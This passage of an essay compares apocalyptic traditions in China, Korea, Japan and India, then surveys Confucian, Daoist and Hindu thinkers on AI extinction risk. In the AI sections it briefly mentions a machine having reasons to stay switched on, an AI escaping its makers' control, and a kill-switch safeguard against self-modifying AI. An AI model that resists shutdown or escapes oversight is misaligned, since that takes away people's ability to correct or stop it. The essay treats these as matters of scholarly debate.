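Nattier could not find this three-age scheme in any Indian text, though historians once assumed it came from India. The Sanskrit phrase behind it meant only "the latter time", the period after the Buddha's death. Chinese translators around 400 CE sometimes used a word that suggested a *last* time, and Chinese readers, who already knew of two ages, took this for a third. The monk Huisi set out the full sequence in 558, giving the ages 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Ten thousand is the traditional Chinese number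 for "forever", so Nattier thinks the scheme was hopeful in one way, because the teaching would never quite die. If she is right, the best-known end-time doctrine in East Asia is largely a Chinese creation, which counts against the view that only the West was interested in how history ends.

From 574 to 577 Emperor Wu of the Northern Zhou dynasty closed monasteries, melted down statues and destroyed scriptures across northern China. Marra (1988), in *The Development of Mappo Thought in Japan (I)*, writes that this gave believers the historical proof of Buddhism's prophesied decline that they had lacked.

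One response was the movement founded by the monk Xinxing (540–594), usually called the Three Stages. Its members treated everyone they met as a Buddha but regarded themselves as capable only of evil, and they ran a charitable fund in the capital called the Inexhaustible Storehouse. Marra, like most scholars, describes the movement as a religion for the last of the three ages. Hubbard (1996), in *Mo Fa, The Three Levels Movement*, had believed this too, until he searched nearly 200,000 characters of its surviving texts and found the word *mofa* only nine times, never as the last of three periods. The "stages" are levels of ability. People of the third level are so full of false views that they can't tell good teaching from bad, and they need a religion made for them. The texts do say that such people took over at some date after the Buddha's death, but they variously give 1,000, 1,500 or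 1,600 years. Xinxing's followers thus thought they lived among corrupted people, but cared little about which period they lived in. Officials suppressed the movement several times, and it eventually died out.

In an inscription of 628 at Fangshan, south-west of Beijing, the monk Jingwan calculated that the world had entered the final age 75 years earlier. He had begun to carve the Buddhist scriptures into stone and store them in caves on the mountain. Others continued after he died in 639, and according to China Daily, the work went on for more than a thousand years. The Buddhist blogger Jayarava puts the total at around 15,000 tablets.

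The Heidelberg Academy, which studies these carvings, writes in *Buddhist stone inscriptions in China* that the monks wanted the scriptures to survive "the end of the world they expected". That phrase is too strong if it means human extinction. In another inscription, Jingwan explains that the stones are to serve as a master copy when Buddhism is in trouble, and asks that nobody open the cave as long as the scriptures can be found elsewhere. His plan assumes that people will still be there to read them. Fangshan is nonetheless strong evidence that a prophecy can move people to act.

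### The year 1052

Monks calculated the start of the final age from the year of the Buddha's death and the lengths of the first two ages. Modern scholars mostly put the death in the fifth century BCE or somewhat later. Chinese Buddhists, who were competing with Daoists over whose founder was older, preferred 949 BCE. Counting from that year, the final age began in 552 CE if the first age lasted 500 years and the second 1,000, or in 1052 CE if each lasted 1,000.

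Jingwan used the first calculation, which put the start of the final age in 552. That date was unwelcome in Japan because, according to the court's own chronicle, a Korean king had sent the emperor the first Buddhist image in the same year. The religion that the government relied on to protect the country would have arrived just as it stopped being effective. Marra describes how ninth-century monks avoided this conclusion. One of them, Gen'ei, argued around 840 that the first age had lasted a thousand years, which moved the start of the final age to 1052, and said that people need not fear something so far off.

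Two centuries later, the predicted start of the final age, 1052, was near. In 1007 Fujiwara no Michinaga, the most powerful man at court, buried scriptures on a mountain to preserve them until Maitreya came. In 1052 his son Yorimichi turned a country villa into a temple, and the next year he finished its hall for Amida, the Buddha who had vowed to bring those who called on him to his Pure Land in the west. A chronicle has the entry "We enter the age of the Final Dharma." As Jackie Stone recounts in *Seeking Enlightenment in the Last Age*, these fears might have faded in calmer times, but the great monasteries fielded private armies, warrior clans fought over the court, and earthquakes, famines and epidemics continued through most of the thirteenth century. Stone thinks that by the late twelfth century most Japanese believed they were living in the final age. This is hard to know, since court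 diaries are among the main evidence, but the belief certainly spread beyond the monasteries.

Belief in the final age also changed what people did. The monk Hōnen (1133–1212), who is said to have read the entire Buddhist canon five times in search of a practice that suited people like him, decided that nobody in this age could reach enlightenment by effort. They could only chant Amida's name and be reborn in the Pure Land. Hōnen argued that the name contained all of Amida's virtues, so chanting it could replace every other practice, and that anybody could do it. His argument applied only to the final age, because the harder path would still have been open in an earlier one. Pure Land Buddhism became one of the largest religious traditions in Japan, which makes the final age among the most consequential end-time beliefs anywhere. However, people feared dying in bad times without hope of enlightenment.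 They took it for granted that others would live after them, and they expected the final age to last some ten thousand years more.

The prophet Nichiren (1222–1282) thought that much worse would follow the earthquakes, famines and epidemics Japan had already suffered. He submitted a treatise to the country's rulers on 16 July 1260, according to *Establishing the Correct Teaching for the Peace of the Land* (2020), an article in World Tribune, the newspaper of a modern Nichiren movement. He blamed the disasters on official support for false teachers, especially Hōnen's followers. Scripture listed the calamities that befall a country that abandons the true teaching, and he warned that the two yet to happen, civil strife and foreign invasion, would come next unless the government changed course. Mongol fleets attacked in 1274 and again in 1281.

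Nichiren's warning, like Jonah's to Nineveh, was conditional, and the disaster was close enough to frighten a government, which exiled him twice. But it threatened a country and, through it, a religion. In *How to Repulse Foreign Invaders*, Nichiren wrote that if Japan were destroyed there was "no doubt that Buddhism also will be destroyed". He correctly predicted an invasion, but that did not show he was right about its cause.

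### The last king of Shambhala

Indian Buddhists also prophesied a world war in the *Kalachakra Tantra*, a Sanskrit scripture of the early eleventh century, when the Muslim ruler Mahmud of Ghazni was raiding north-western India. In Hindu prophecy, Kalki will be born in a village named Shambhala. The Buddhist writers made Shambhala a hidden kingdom to the north and turned Kalki into a title, which 25 kings hold for a century each. The last of them will ride out with a great army, defeat the barbarians who by then rule the world, and begin a new golden age.

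The barbarians are almost certainly Muslims. They pray five times a day and name their god when they slaughter animals, and their teachers include Adam, Abraham, Moses, Jesus, Muhammad and the Mahdi. Their religion is prophesied to last 1,800 years from 624 CE, which puts the war in about 2424.

Critics of Tibetan Buddhism, such as the German writers Victor and Victoria Trimondi, have called this a Buddhist holy war against Islam. Defenders cite a passage in the same scripture saying that the true battle takes place inside the meditator's body, where the barbarian king stands for ignorance and bad conduct, and that the war outside is a kind of illusion. Alexander Berzin, an American translator and teacher, adds that the scripture's list of prophets ending with the Mahdi fits the Ismailis, a branch of Shia Islam that held the city of Multan at the time, so the hostility was towards one group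 of neighbours and not all Muslims. Both replies have some force, but the allegory works only if readers can picture the enemy, and the scripture uses a living religion as that enemy.

Buddhists who had heard of the Mahdi knew something of how Muslims thought history would end, and may have modelled their prophecy of a final war partly on it. That prophecy is the Buddhist one most like the Book of Revelation, but it is also the weakest evidence that Asians developed such ideas independently. The prophecies of the ten-year lifespan and the feast at Kaushambi are older than Islam, so they could not have been based on it.

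The prophesied Shambhala war destroys an order and leaves humanity better off, and it is still about four hundred years away. But in 1921, Mongolian soldiers fighting Chinese troops are said to have marched to a song about dying in battle and being reborn in the army of Shambhala's king.

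## End-time movements in China, Korea and Japan

In the first half of 3 BC, thousands of people in north-east China left home and travelled the roads because they believed a goddess, the Queen Mother of the West, was about to appear. They passed her tokens from hand to hand, crossed 26 districts on the way to the capital, and carried written charms meant to keep them from dying. Espesset (2009) regards this as arguably the earliest large religious movement on record in China (*Latter Han religious mass movements and the early Daoist church*). The crowds had no leader, and officials did not see them as a threat.

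Two centuries later Zhang Jue led a movement that posed a much greater threat to the government. He had spent over ten years treating the sick during a time of epidemics and famine. His patients knelt, confessed their faults and drank holy water, and he counted those who recovered as believers and the rest as unbelievers. In 184 CE his followers, known as the Yellow Turbans, rose against the Han dynasty with the slogan "Azure Heaven is dead; Yellow Heaven should rule." They chose that year because it began a new sixty-year calendar cycle, which they thought was a good omen. Some of them later told the general Cao Cao that the change was a revolution in the heavens and that he could not stop it.

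Zhang wanted to found a new dynasty and restore balance to the cosmos, so he expected the existing order to end and people to live on under a better one. Government troops crushed the main rising within ten months. Official histories put his following in the hundreds of thousands, but Espesset distrusts such figures because commanders in a campaign in the year 212 inflated their count of dead rebels tenfold.

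### Li Hong and Maitreya

The *Scripture of Divine Incantations*, a fifth-century Daoist work, is much closer to the Book of Revelation. *Millenarianism* (Shek, 2005) summarises its prophecy. Evil has built up until the world can bear no more, and a *renchen* year will bring floods several thousand feet high and epidemics of every kind. Li Hong, a form of the deified philosopher Laozi, will rescue his believers and throw everyone else away like chaff. Afterwards one sowing will yield nine crops, people will live for three thousand years, and no wicked people will remain. Believers who could not read were safe if they owned a copy of the scripture.

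Readers generally took the year to be 392, which had passed by the time the scripture was finished. But a *renchen* year comes every sixty years, and the next one fell in 452. If a prophecy dated by this calendar failed, believers could apply it to the next *renchen* year without rewriting it. Many rebels of the fourth and fifth centuries claimed to be Li Hong.

Chinese Buddhists developed a very similar prophecy about Prince Moonlight, a minor figure from the Buddha's legend, and then about Maitreya. In the accepted scriptures Maitreya arrives in a time of peace, but Hughes (2014, *Waiting for Darkness*) found Chinese texts outside the canon in which he comes amid chaos and destruction. From the fifth century, many people also expected him to come soon. In 515 a monk named Faqing told his rebels that a new Buddha had appeared, and that killing one enemy made a man a bodhisattva, a being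 on the way to Buddhahood.

The Dutch historian Erik Zürcher showed in 1982 that these Buddhist prophecies had much in common with Daoist ones, and thought that the two religions had merged at this level. Patheos' *Popular Themes in Chinese Eschatology* quotes his description of a sixth-century text with "cosmic disasters, the apocalyptic battle, Maitreya's descent" and the separation of the saved from the rest. David Ownby, a historian of Chinese sects, wrote a chapter on Western studies of the Taiping war titled *Is There a Chinese Millenarian Tradition?* (2002). He dates the first millenarian sects in China to the end of the Han dynasty, when Buddhist ideas about ages that end in calamity mixed with Daoist hopes of a saviour and with popular religion.

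"Native" is therefore only roughly accurate. The ideas of Maitreya and of cycles of destruction came from India, and the encyclopedia article *Millenarianism and Millenarian Movements* raises the possibility that Zoroastrians influenced the belief in Maitreya. If Zoroastrian ideas also reached Jewish writers, as some historians think, then Li Hong's floods and the beasts in John's Revelation could share a distant origin. But the first Christian missionary known to have worked in China arrived in 635, so Christian preaching there did not influence the earlier prophecies.

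### The White Lotus

In 1351 the preacher Han Shantong told labourers repairing the Grand Canal that he had found a statue bearing a prophecy of disasters. According to *Messianism and the Heaven and Earth Society* (ter Haar, 1993), Han announced the coming of Maitreya and of an assistant called the Luminous King. The authorities soon executed him, but his son took the title Small Luminous King and the revolt spread. One of its soldiers, a former travelling monk named Zhu Yuanzhang, later conquered China. He called his dynasty Ming, "luminous", probably to borrow some of the prophecy's appeal, but then based his authority on other things.

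Shek identifies the Luminous King as a figure from Manichaeism, an Iranian religion in which light finally defeats darkness, while ter Haar places him in an older Buddhist tradition. Neither explanation involves Christianity. This revolt helped bring down the Mongol rulers of China.

Later governments used "White Lotus" as a label for almost any banned sect of this kind. Many sects worshipped the Eternal Mother, the ancestor of humanity, who longs to bring her lost children home. These sects divided time into three ages, each with its own Buddha, and expected floods, earthquakes and epidemics to open the third. The disasters would separate the elect from the doomed, and Maitreya would lead the survivors to the Eternal Mother.

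In *Modern Daoist Eschatology*, Goossaert (2014) found end-time beliefs among the Chinese gentry, though some scholars look for them only among rebels and sects. The beliefs appear in scriptures that worshippers produced by spirit-writing, in which a god is believed to move the medium's brush. In one from the 1190s, the Jade Emperor, who governs heaven, examines the record of human sins and sends demons to take people away. Other gods plead for humanity, and the god Wenchang receives the task of teaching people to behave better, "so that the human race is not entirely annihilated."

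A scripture from around 1800 predicts fire, flood, war, pests and plague within a few decades and blames them on the slaughter of animals. It includes advice on how to earn merit fastest in the time left. According to the text, a person who stops killing animals saves himself, and if everybody stops, the disaster will not come.

This resembles the AI extinction narrative more than Revelation does, because people cause the danger, it is decades away at most, and they can still prevent it. Goossaert calls it an eschatology of threat rather than certainty. Philip Clart, another historian of Chinese religion, objected that the threat is only a way to get people to listen to moral teaching, and that the texts are about social order, not the end of time. Goossaert concedes that this is true of many of them, and cites Ownby's observation that people can recite frightening scriptures without living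 in fear. But he thinks some of the writers meant the threat seriously, and notes that educated men used these ideas to make sense of the wars of the nineteenth century. Even in these texts, the loss is not permanent, because another age follows.

### The Taiping war

The worst of those wars began with a man who kept failing the civil service examinations. Hong Xiuquan had dramatic visions in 1837, and some years later decided that a Christian tract explained them. He concluded that he was God's second son, the younger brother of Jesus, and that his task was to rid China of demons, among whom he counted its Manchu rulers. His followers rebelled in 1850, and in 1853 they captured Nanjing, which he identified with the New Jerusalem of Revelation. He promised land to men and women in equal shares. By the time the Qing dynasty defeated him in 1864, between 20 and 30 million people had died, according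 to the estimates in Marginal Revolution's *Could China Have Gone Christian?*

*Origins of the Taiping Vision*, a study of how foreign ideas took hold in China, recommends close attention to the exact words in which they arrived. Hong's name for his state, for example, combines *taiping*, "highest peace", which was the ideal of the Yellow Turbans, with *tianguo*, "heavenly kingdom", which comes from the Christian kingdom of God. According to *River of Fire*, a ChinaFile review of Jonathan Spence's history of the movement, Spence portrays Hong as a Chinese millenarian transformed by Christian doctrines.

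The Taiping Rebellion, China's deadliest end-time war, only partly supports the view that Asia got its end-time ideas from the West. Hong Xiuquan's claim to be Jesus's brother depended on the Bible. The belief that a heaven-sent ruler would overthrow a corrupt dynasty owed less to it, and had helped put the Ming on the throne five centuries earlier.

### Korea's great opening

Korea's best-known book of prophecy, the *Jeonggamnok*, was worrying officials by 1739, before Korea had a Christian church. It predicted that the ruling Yi family would fall after a time of war and famine, that a man named Jeong would found a new dynasty at Mount Gyeryong, and that people could survive in ten places of refuge. Rebels used the prophecy in 1811. The Yi dynasty fell in 1910, when Japan annexed Korea.

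In 1860 Choe Je-u had a vision of the Lord of Heaven and founded Donghak, or "Eastern Learning", to oppose the "Western Learning" of the Catholics. He taught that 50,000 years had passed since the opening of heaven and earth (*gaebyeok*) and that a second great opening was near, and he connected it with a strange disease then spreading through the world. The government suspected him of being a Catholic, partly because he used the Catholic word for God, and beheaded him in 1864. Thirty years later his followers led a peasant uprising, which Korean and Japanese troops put down.

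Kang Il-sun, who grew up in late nineteenth-century Korea, inspired several religions that still teach a "great opening", the start of a new age. *The Millenarian Myth Ethnocentrized* (Pokorny 2020) describes one of them, Jeungsando, whose members believe that Kang was God in human form. They think the universe has a year lasting 129,600 ordinary years, a figure Shao Yong used in eleventh-century China, and that its summer is about to turn into autumn. They expect a world war, a pandemic and a shift of the Earth's poles to kill the unfaithful over three years. Believers expect to survive the pandemic with a healing chant in Korean and live for up to 1,200 years. Eventually, they believe, a cosmic winter will stop all life until spring.

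The cosmic winter is human extinction in the weak sense, and it is more than 30,000 years away if the seasons are equal in length. The nearer catastrophe leaves survivors. Won Buddhism, another Korean movement, shares the idea of a turning point between ages, but its founder rejected the belief that the world would be destroyed. He expected gradual moral progress led by Korea.

The Dami Mission took its doctrine from American Protestants. Its founder, Lee Jang-rim, had translated an American novel about the Rapture, the event that Singler compared with the singularity. He announced that Christ would lift believers into the sky at midnight on 28 October 1992, and that everyone else would face seven years of war and famine. Thousands of people believed him, and some left their jobs or sold their homes. Prosecutors arrested Lee for fraud a month before the date, after finding that he had bought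 bonds maturing in May 1993. Police and reporters waited with the congregations on the night, but midnight passed and nothing happened.

### Japan from Omoto to Aum

In 1892 a poor widow named Deguchi Nao began to speak and write on behalf of Ushitora no Konjin, a god whom Japanese villagers feared. The god promised to tear down a world in which the strong devoured the weak and rebuild it. Her movement, Omoto, drew on Shinto and folk religion, and some of its leaders expected the reconstruction around 1921. The police raided Omoto that year and again in 1935, when they demolished its buildings. A former senior member, Okada Mokichi, founded what became the Religion of World Salvation. Its followers expect a Great Purification by disease, natural disaster and a third world war. Pokorny notes that they think human action could avert at least part of it.

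Books about disaster sold in huge numbers in Japan in 1973, a year of anxiety about oil and pollution. In Komatsu Sakyo's novel *Japan Sinks*, earthquakes drag the country under the sea. In *The Great Prophecies of Nostradamus*, the journalist Goto Ben used a verse by the sixteenth-century French astrologer, about a king of terror who comes from the sky in July 1999, to warn that humanity might be wiped out. Goto's warning went further than those of the temples and sects because it included no chosen people who would survive. He took the prophecy from Europe, but the interpretation was largely his own, since Nostradamus claimed that his prophecies ran to the year 3797.

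Asahara Shoko, a yoga teacher, combined many of these ideas in Aum Shinrikyo. He worshipped the Hindu god Shiva, taught Tibetan meditation, and planned to build the Buddhist kingdom of Shambhala in Japan. He also studied Nostradamus and the Book of Revelation, and declared himself Christ in a 1992 book. At first he taught that Aum could prevent a nuclear Armageddon if enough people joined. After the group's 25 candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, he increasingly taught that only his followers would survive Armageddon.

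Aum's scientists then made sarin, a nerve gas. Asahara justified murder by invoking *phowa*, a Tibetan Buddhist practice in which a teacher guides a dying person's mind to a better rebirth, much as Faqing had promised his killers spiritual rank. On 20 March 1995, with a police raid approaching, members released the gas on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed fourteen people, one of whom died in 2020, and injured thousands. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018.

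Aum's beliefs do not divide neatly into Asian and Western parts. The word "Armageddon" came from Revelation, but the Buddhist prophecy of Shambhala already included a final war and a golden age.

### The movements side by side

| Movement | Sources | Predicted event | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Turbans | Chinese cosmology, healing cults | New heaven, new dynasty | 184 | Defeated |
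| *Divine Incantations* | Daoist, some Buddhist | Floods and plagues; believers survive | 392, or a later *renchen* year | Did not happen |
| Maitreya and White Lotus sects | Buddhist, Daoist, perhaps Manichaean | Disasters, then a perfect world for the faithful | Soon | Helped end Mongol rule; later dynasties banned them |
| Spirit-written scriptures | Daoist, Confucian morals | Demons kill most or all people unless they reform | Usually none | Officials published them |
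| *Jeonggamnok* | Korean prophecy and geomancy | New dynasty after war and famine | None agreed | Japan took over in 1910 |
| Taiping | Christian and Chinese | God's kingdom replaces Manchu rule | From 1850 | Defeated; 20 to 30 million dead |
| Donghak | Korean and Chinese, with a Catholic word for God | New age of the world | From 1860 | Founder executed, 1894 rising defeated |
| Jeungsando | Korean, Chinese, Buddhist | War, pandemic, pole shift; believers survive | Soon | Still waiting |
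| Omoto | Shinto and folk religion | World torn down and rebuilt | About 1921 | Police suppressed it twice |
| Goto's Nostradamus | French astrology | Possible end of humanity | July 1999 | Did not happen |
| Dami Mission | American Protestant | Rapture, then seven years of disaster | 28 October 1992 | Did not happen |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Buddhist, Hindu, biblical, Nostradamus | Nuclear war; members survive | By about 2000 | Sarin attacks |

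The Yellow Turbans, the *Divine Incantations* and the first Maitreya revolts are older than any known Christian mission to China, so they refute the claim that Asian traditions have no equivalent of the Western apocalypse. The mixed movements add little to that case, but they show that many people in East Asia found imported apocalypses believable. Almost all the movements expected some people to survive the fall of an order or the death of most of humanity. Few in the table expected permanent human extinction, an idea that was also rare in Europe before the study of fossils.

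### Fringe beliefs, East and West

Dismissing groups such as Li Hong's rebels as irrelevant to Asian culture because they were marginal and governments suppressed them would mean dismissing Europe's suppressed movements too. Around 400 CE Augustine interpreted the thousand-year reign in Revelation as the present age of the Church, and most theologians followed him for centuries. Gow (2012), reviewing Richard Landes's history of millenarian movements, *Heaven on Earth*, describes how Landes contrasts apocalyptic prophets with the "anti-apocalyptic, Augustinian" scholars who doubt them. In 1534 radical Protestants declared the German city of Münster the New Jerusalem. The city's bishop retook it with an army the next year and had their leaders executed in January 1536.

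Some Chinese believers were also powerful. Hughes shows in *Worldly Saviors and Imperial Authority in Medieval Chinese Buddhism* that Yang Jian, who founded the Sui dynasty in 581, and Wu Zhao, the only woman to rule China in her own name, both identified themselves with Buddhist saviours. A collection published in Beijing in 1806 includes a scripture in which the god Wenchang warns that millions of demons and divine soldiers are coming to kill sinners. Zhu Gui, who edited the collection, had tutored the emperor and was, in Goossaert's view, arguably the most powerful official in the empire. The government had finished a ruinous war against millenarian rebels only two years before. The scripture recommends daily recitation of a moral tract that, missionaries complained, the Chinese printed in larger numbers than the Bible.

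### What Confucian officials kept out

Official Confucian teaching is better evidence of a difference between East and West. Confucius looked back to a golden age under the sage-kings Yao and Shun, and the *Classic of Rites* also places its ideal society in the distant past. For centuries, candidates for government posts memorised books like these, none of which ends with a last battle or a returning saviour. European churchmen also persecuted prophets who named the date of the end, but they kept Revelation in the Bible and recited in the creed that Christ would come to judge the living and the dead. Chinese magistrates who jailed such prophets had no comparable official doctrine.

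Shek attributes the magistrates' hostility partly to how sect members lived. They treated one another as brothers and sisters, which weakened the family ties at the centre of Confucian ethics, and women had nearly equal standing. Above all, anyone who expected a third age thought that the present dynasty would not last. Goossaert draws a similar conclusion from the scriptures that officials tolerated. The authorities policed who could speak about the end, and for what purpose. A rebel could claim to be Maitreya in the flesh and demand the throne, whereas a god who stayed in heaven and dictated moral advice all over the country was no rival to the emperor.

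The difference is therefore more in public teaching than in private belief. Even Zhu Xi, the orthodox interpreter of Confucius, expected human wickedness to bring everything to ruin one day. Goossaert adds that the disciples and heirs who edited officials' biographies removed religious material they found embarrassing, so the Confucian elite looks less interested in such prophecies in the written record than it was. Writers who judge Chinese attitudes to the future by the Confucian classics will also underestimate this interest.

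China's government still punishes unauthorised prophecy. In December 2012 police detained hundreds of members of the Church of Almighty God, a new religion with Christian roots, for spreading rumours that the world was about to end. Because people can be arrested for predicting doom, they have a reason to keep their fears to themselves, and outsiders can easily conclude that they aren't afraid.

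## What Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Hindu writers say about advanced AI

Chinese police detain people for predicting the end of the world, but Chinese philosophers and scientists argue in print about whether AI could destroy humanity. Some cite the classics to explain why they are calm, while others cite them to warn of danger. Hindu and Buddhist writers are divided too.

### A world already shared with stronger beings

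Song, who found less panic about AI in the East, makes the fullest case for calm. She begins with the *I Ching* (*Book of Changes*), an ancient Chinese divination manual that influenced both Confucians and Daoists. It groups humanity with heaven and earth, and people are supposed to help the other two flourish. Buddhists go further, holding that all sentient beings are equal. People who never placed themselves at the top of the universe have less status to lose when something cleverer arrives. Daoists also tell many stories about immortals, so Song suggests that AI could be "just another form of super-being" to them. In a later chapter, described in the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*, she proposes treating AI systems as "companions" within a human ethical order.

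The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports on a workshop the institute held with the University of Cambridge in August 2020. One speaker, Gai Fei, who studies Daoism at Yunnan University, contrasted the gods of Greek myth and the monotheistic religions, who rank above people, with Chinese gods and spirits, who deal with people more directly, often bless those who treat them well, and may once have been human. Someone raised on stories about these Chinese gods might see a superhuman machine as a powerful neighbour rather than a rival.

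Confucians believe in graded love: they owe affection to their parents, care to other people, and considerate treatment to animals and things. The philosopher Li Chenyang thinks AI systems could fit into this scale, and could even count as moral agents without being our equals. He argues that a follower of Kant would find this harder to accept, because Kant gives all rational beings the same standing.

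Song is most persuasive when she urges people to compete less. AI companies are racing each other, and less competitive people would be more likely to slow down when a system looked dangerous.

The comparison of gods is less convincing. It omits Western angels and the demons that the Jade Emperor sends to kill sinners in Chinese scriptures. Ancient Chinese thinkers were also suspicious of machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, a gardener refuses to use a device for drawing water because he thinks ingenious machines give people scheming minds. According to Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds made people in the fifth to third centuries BCE worry about "destruction beyond human control". The historian Zhang Baichun told the Berggruen workshop that Mohists, Daoists and Confucians were all apprehensive about new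 technology, but that Chinese people kept inventing things. If he is right, the classics are a poor guide to what Chinese engineers will do, whether the classics recommend fear or calm.

*Machine Decision Is Not Final*, excerpted in Big Think (2025), points out that Song attributes China's lack of fear to schools of thought whose early followers often criticised machines. It adds that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business and national interests. In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, D'Ambrosio (2025) warns against looking for a verdict in the Daoist classics, since they have "absolutely nothing to say about AI". But he takes from them a suspicion of anyone who promises to predict and control the world. That suspicion could apply both to researchers who are sure they can control a superintelligence and to those who are sure they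 can forecast what it will do.

Song doesn't conclude that AI is safe. She writes that AI is not a natural development and that people who want to live in unity with nature should guide it and sometimes suppress it.

### Chinese warnings from the same classics

Song also says that Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed group of Chinese thinkers. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, which announced the 2020 essay collection she edited, says that they worry about family ties and the care of the elderly. For a Confucian, looking after an aged parent is part of being a good son or daughter, so the worry is that a robot nurse would take over that duty, not that AI would cause extinction.

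Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, does worry about extinction. Ding introduced his views to English readers in *The Bostrom of China?* and reported that he regards superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao's contribution to Song's collection compares unlimited technological progress to gambling. Like Song, he relies on the *Book of Changes*, but while Song is reassured by its teaching that change is normal, Zhao thinks it limits which changes people may make. For him, its central idea is *shengsheng*, the continued flourishing of life. The inventions that the ancient Chinese celebrated, such as ploughs, fishing nets and boats, all helped people to survive. Zhao concludes that nobody should develop a technology that could wipe out the species, because it would defeat the purpose of inventing things.

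Zhao thinks a machine becomes dangerous only when it becomes self-aware, however clever it is. He compares such a machine to the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, an immortal who rampages through heaven and remains a threat to the gods until he becomes a Buddha. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is broader, because a robot can have a reason to stay switched on without being self-aware. Evidence that machines aren't conscious would therefore reassure Zhao but not Omohundro.

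Zhao considers several safeguards. One is almost unlimited energy, so that people and machines would not have to compete for it. Another is a built-in program that would destroy any AI that tried to rewrite its own instructions. He admits that the program is a philosopher's fancy, and that a society dependent on AI might collapse if the program went off. He concludes that the only sure protection is to ban AI that can reflect on itself. A ban would require a worldwide political order that does not exist, which he calls *tianxia*, "all under heaven". In an endorsement on a Fudan University page for a book about superintelligence, he writes that every strategy may fail and hopes that "time will be willing to wait for humanity".

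Zhao also discusses Christianity, but he uses it to explain why people want to build superintelligence. He argues that medieval scholars studied all of creation to understand God, and that this led them to study human beings above all. In his account, their successors came to see people as makers of their own nature, who might even upgrade themselves into something divine. This history is open to dispute, but Zhao and Geraci both see a religious inheritance in the ambition to build godlike machines, though Zhao's own fear comes from a different source.

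Zeng Yi, who works on AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned in *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, February 2026) that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could be catastrophic. He thinks training with human feedback, the usual way of teaching AI systems how to behave, will probably not work on a superintelligence. He wants countries to avoid an arms race, set up an international institution and slow down.

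Zhao and Zeng disagree about the remedy. Zeng hopes that a superintelligence will develop its own empathy and altruism, because rules imposed from outside may not hold. Zhao thinks people are dangerous because of their emotions and values, and would prefer a machine with no desires, like the mind that Buddhists and Daoists try to cultivate. But a machine can do harm without emotions, as in Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

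Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is harder to classify. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows his views over ten years. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity would merge into its evolution, but wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended that article with a line from Turing, in his own classical Chinese translation. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, and in 2023 he signed an international letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he was saying that it was better to build stronger defences than to make AI less powerful.

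Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party in public, and Zeng praises the government's proposals for governing AI in his interview. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that many of their warnings about AI come from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. The worries of Zeng and Huang show that people who grow up with Chinese traditions can have these fears, but both know the Western debate, and Chinese thinkers might not have arrived at the same fears without it.

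### Two Hindus and the end of work

In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, an essay for the magazine Hinduism Today, Katir (2026) concedes that misuse of AI could cause "the annihilation of all mankind". His examples are autonomous weapons that escalate a war within minutes and terrorists who use AI to design a plague. But he thinks such a catastrophe is "profoundly unlikely" because the gods guide the evolution of souls on Earth. He compares the world to a ship that the gods steer away from "apocalyptic icebergs".

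This optimism does not depend on cyclical time. Katir never mentions the world ages or the dissolution at the end of Brahma's day, and the steady spiritual progress he describes is almost the opposite of the decline that the scriptures predict for the Kali Yuga. He mentions reincarnation mainly to say that most of his readers will live to see the next five hundred years. A Christian who trusted in providence could write much the same essay. The gods' guidance is limited comfort even for a Hindu, since the gods also arranged the war in the *Mahabharata*.

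Katir also argues on secular grounds that societies adapted to gunpowder and factories, despite fears that the first would destroy civilisation and the second would leave everyone without work, and that governments agreed on treaties after the atomic bomb. These examples are relevant to the misuse that worries him, because treaties can restrain governments, but much less relevant to an AI system that escapes its makers' control, which he does not discuss.

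Chinmay Pandya helps to lead the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu movement that he says has 100 million members. Pandya (2024) wrote *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter that Huang signed. He expects AI to help with medicine, farming and education if people develop it in a spirit of harmony and service. But he fears that algorithms will come to control everything, and writes that "human beings are slowly becoming irrelevant". Free will matters to him because people need it to fulfil their duties and reach liberation from rebirth.

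Katir and Pandya both expect machines to take over much of what people do. Katir thinks the spare time will let ordinary families meditate as much as monks do, although he expects most people to spend it on entertainment. Pandya thinks people without a role will lose their sense of purpose. He never mentions extinction, and his fear is closer to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI without a decisive battle.

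### Apocalyptic AI in India

By the time Katir wrote, Indian scientists had been discussing American predictions about AI for years. Geraci had first studied these predictions in the West, though he noted in 2010 that different approaches were common in Japan. He then went to India to find out what people there thought, staying at two research institutes in Bengaluru in 2012–13 and 2018–19.

In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci recalls that scientists would first tell him that religion and science had little to do with each other in India, and then describe religious rituals in their laboratories, such as Ayudha Puja, a festival at which Hindus bless their tools. He admits that a scholar of religion may be inclined to find religion wherever he looks.

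IANS's *Rethinking India's global approach to AI* (2022) summarises the book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*. Apocalyptic AI, the hope for godlike machines and immortal digital minds, reached India from the United States and gained a foothold there. Indian scientists and futurists revised it to include traditional Hindu values rather than accepting it uncritically.

Geraci's research supports his view that these hopes took shape in America, but it also shows that people in a mostly Hindu country can find them attractive. A Christian upbringing may help explain who invented the idea of uploading minds, but people may not need one to believe in it. The summary covers only hopes, so it doesn't show whether the fear of extinction spread the same way. Geraci concludes that Silicon Valley should not be the dominant source of the values that guide AI, and that designers everywhere should draw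 on other cultures.

### Buddhists on the end of humanity

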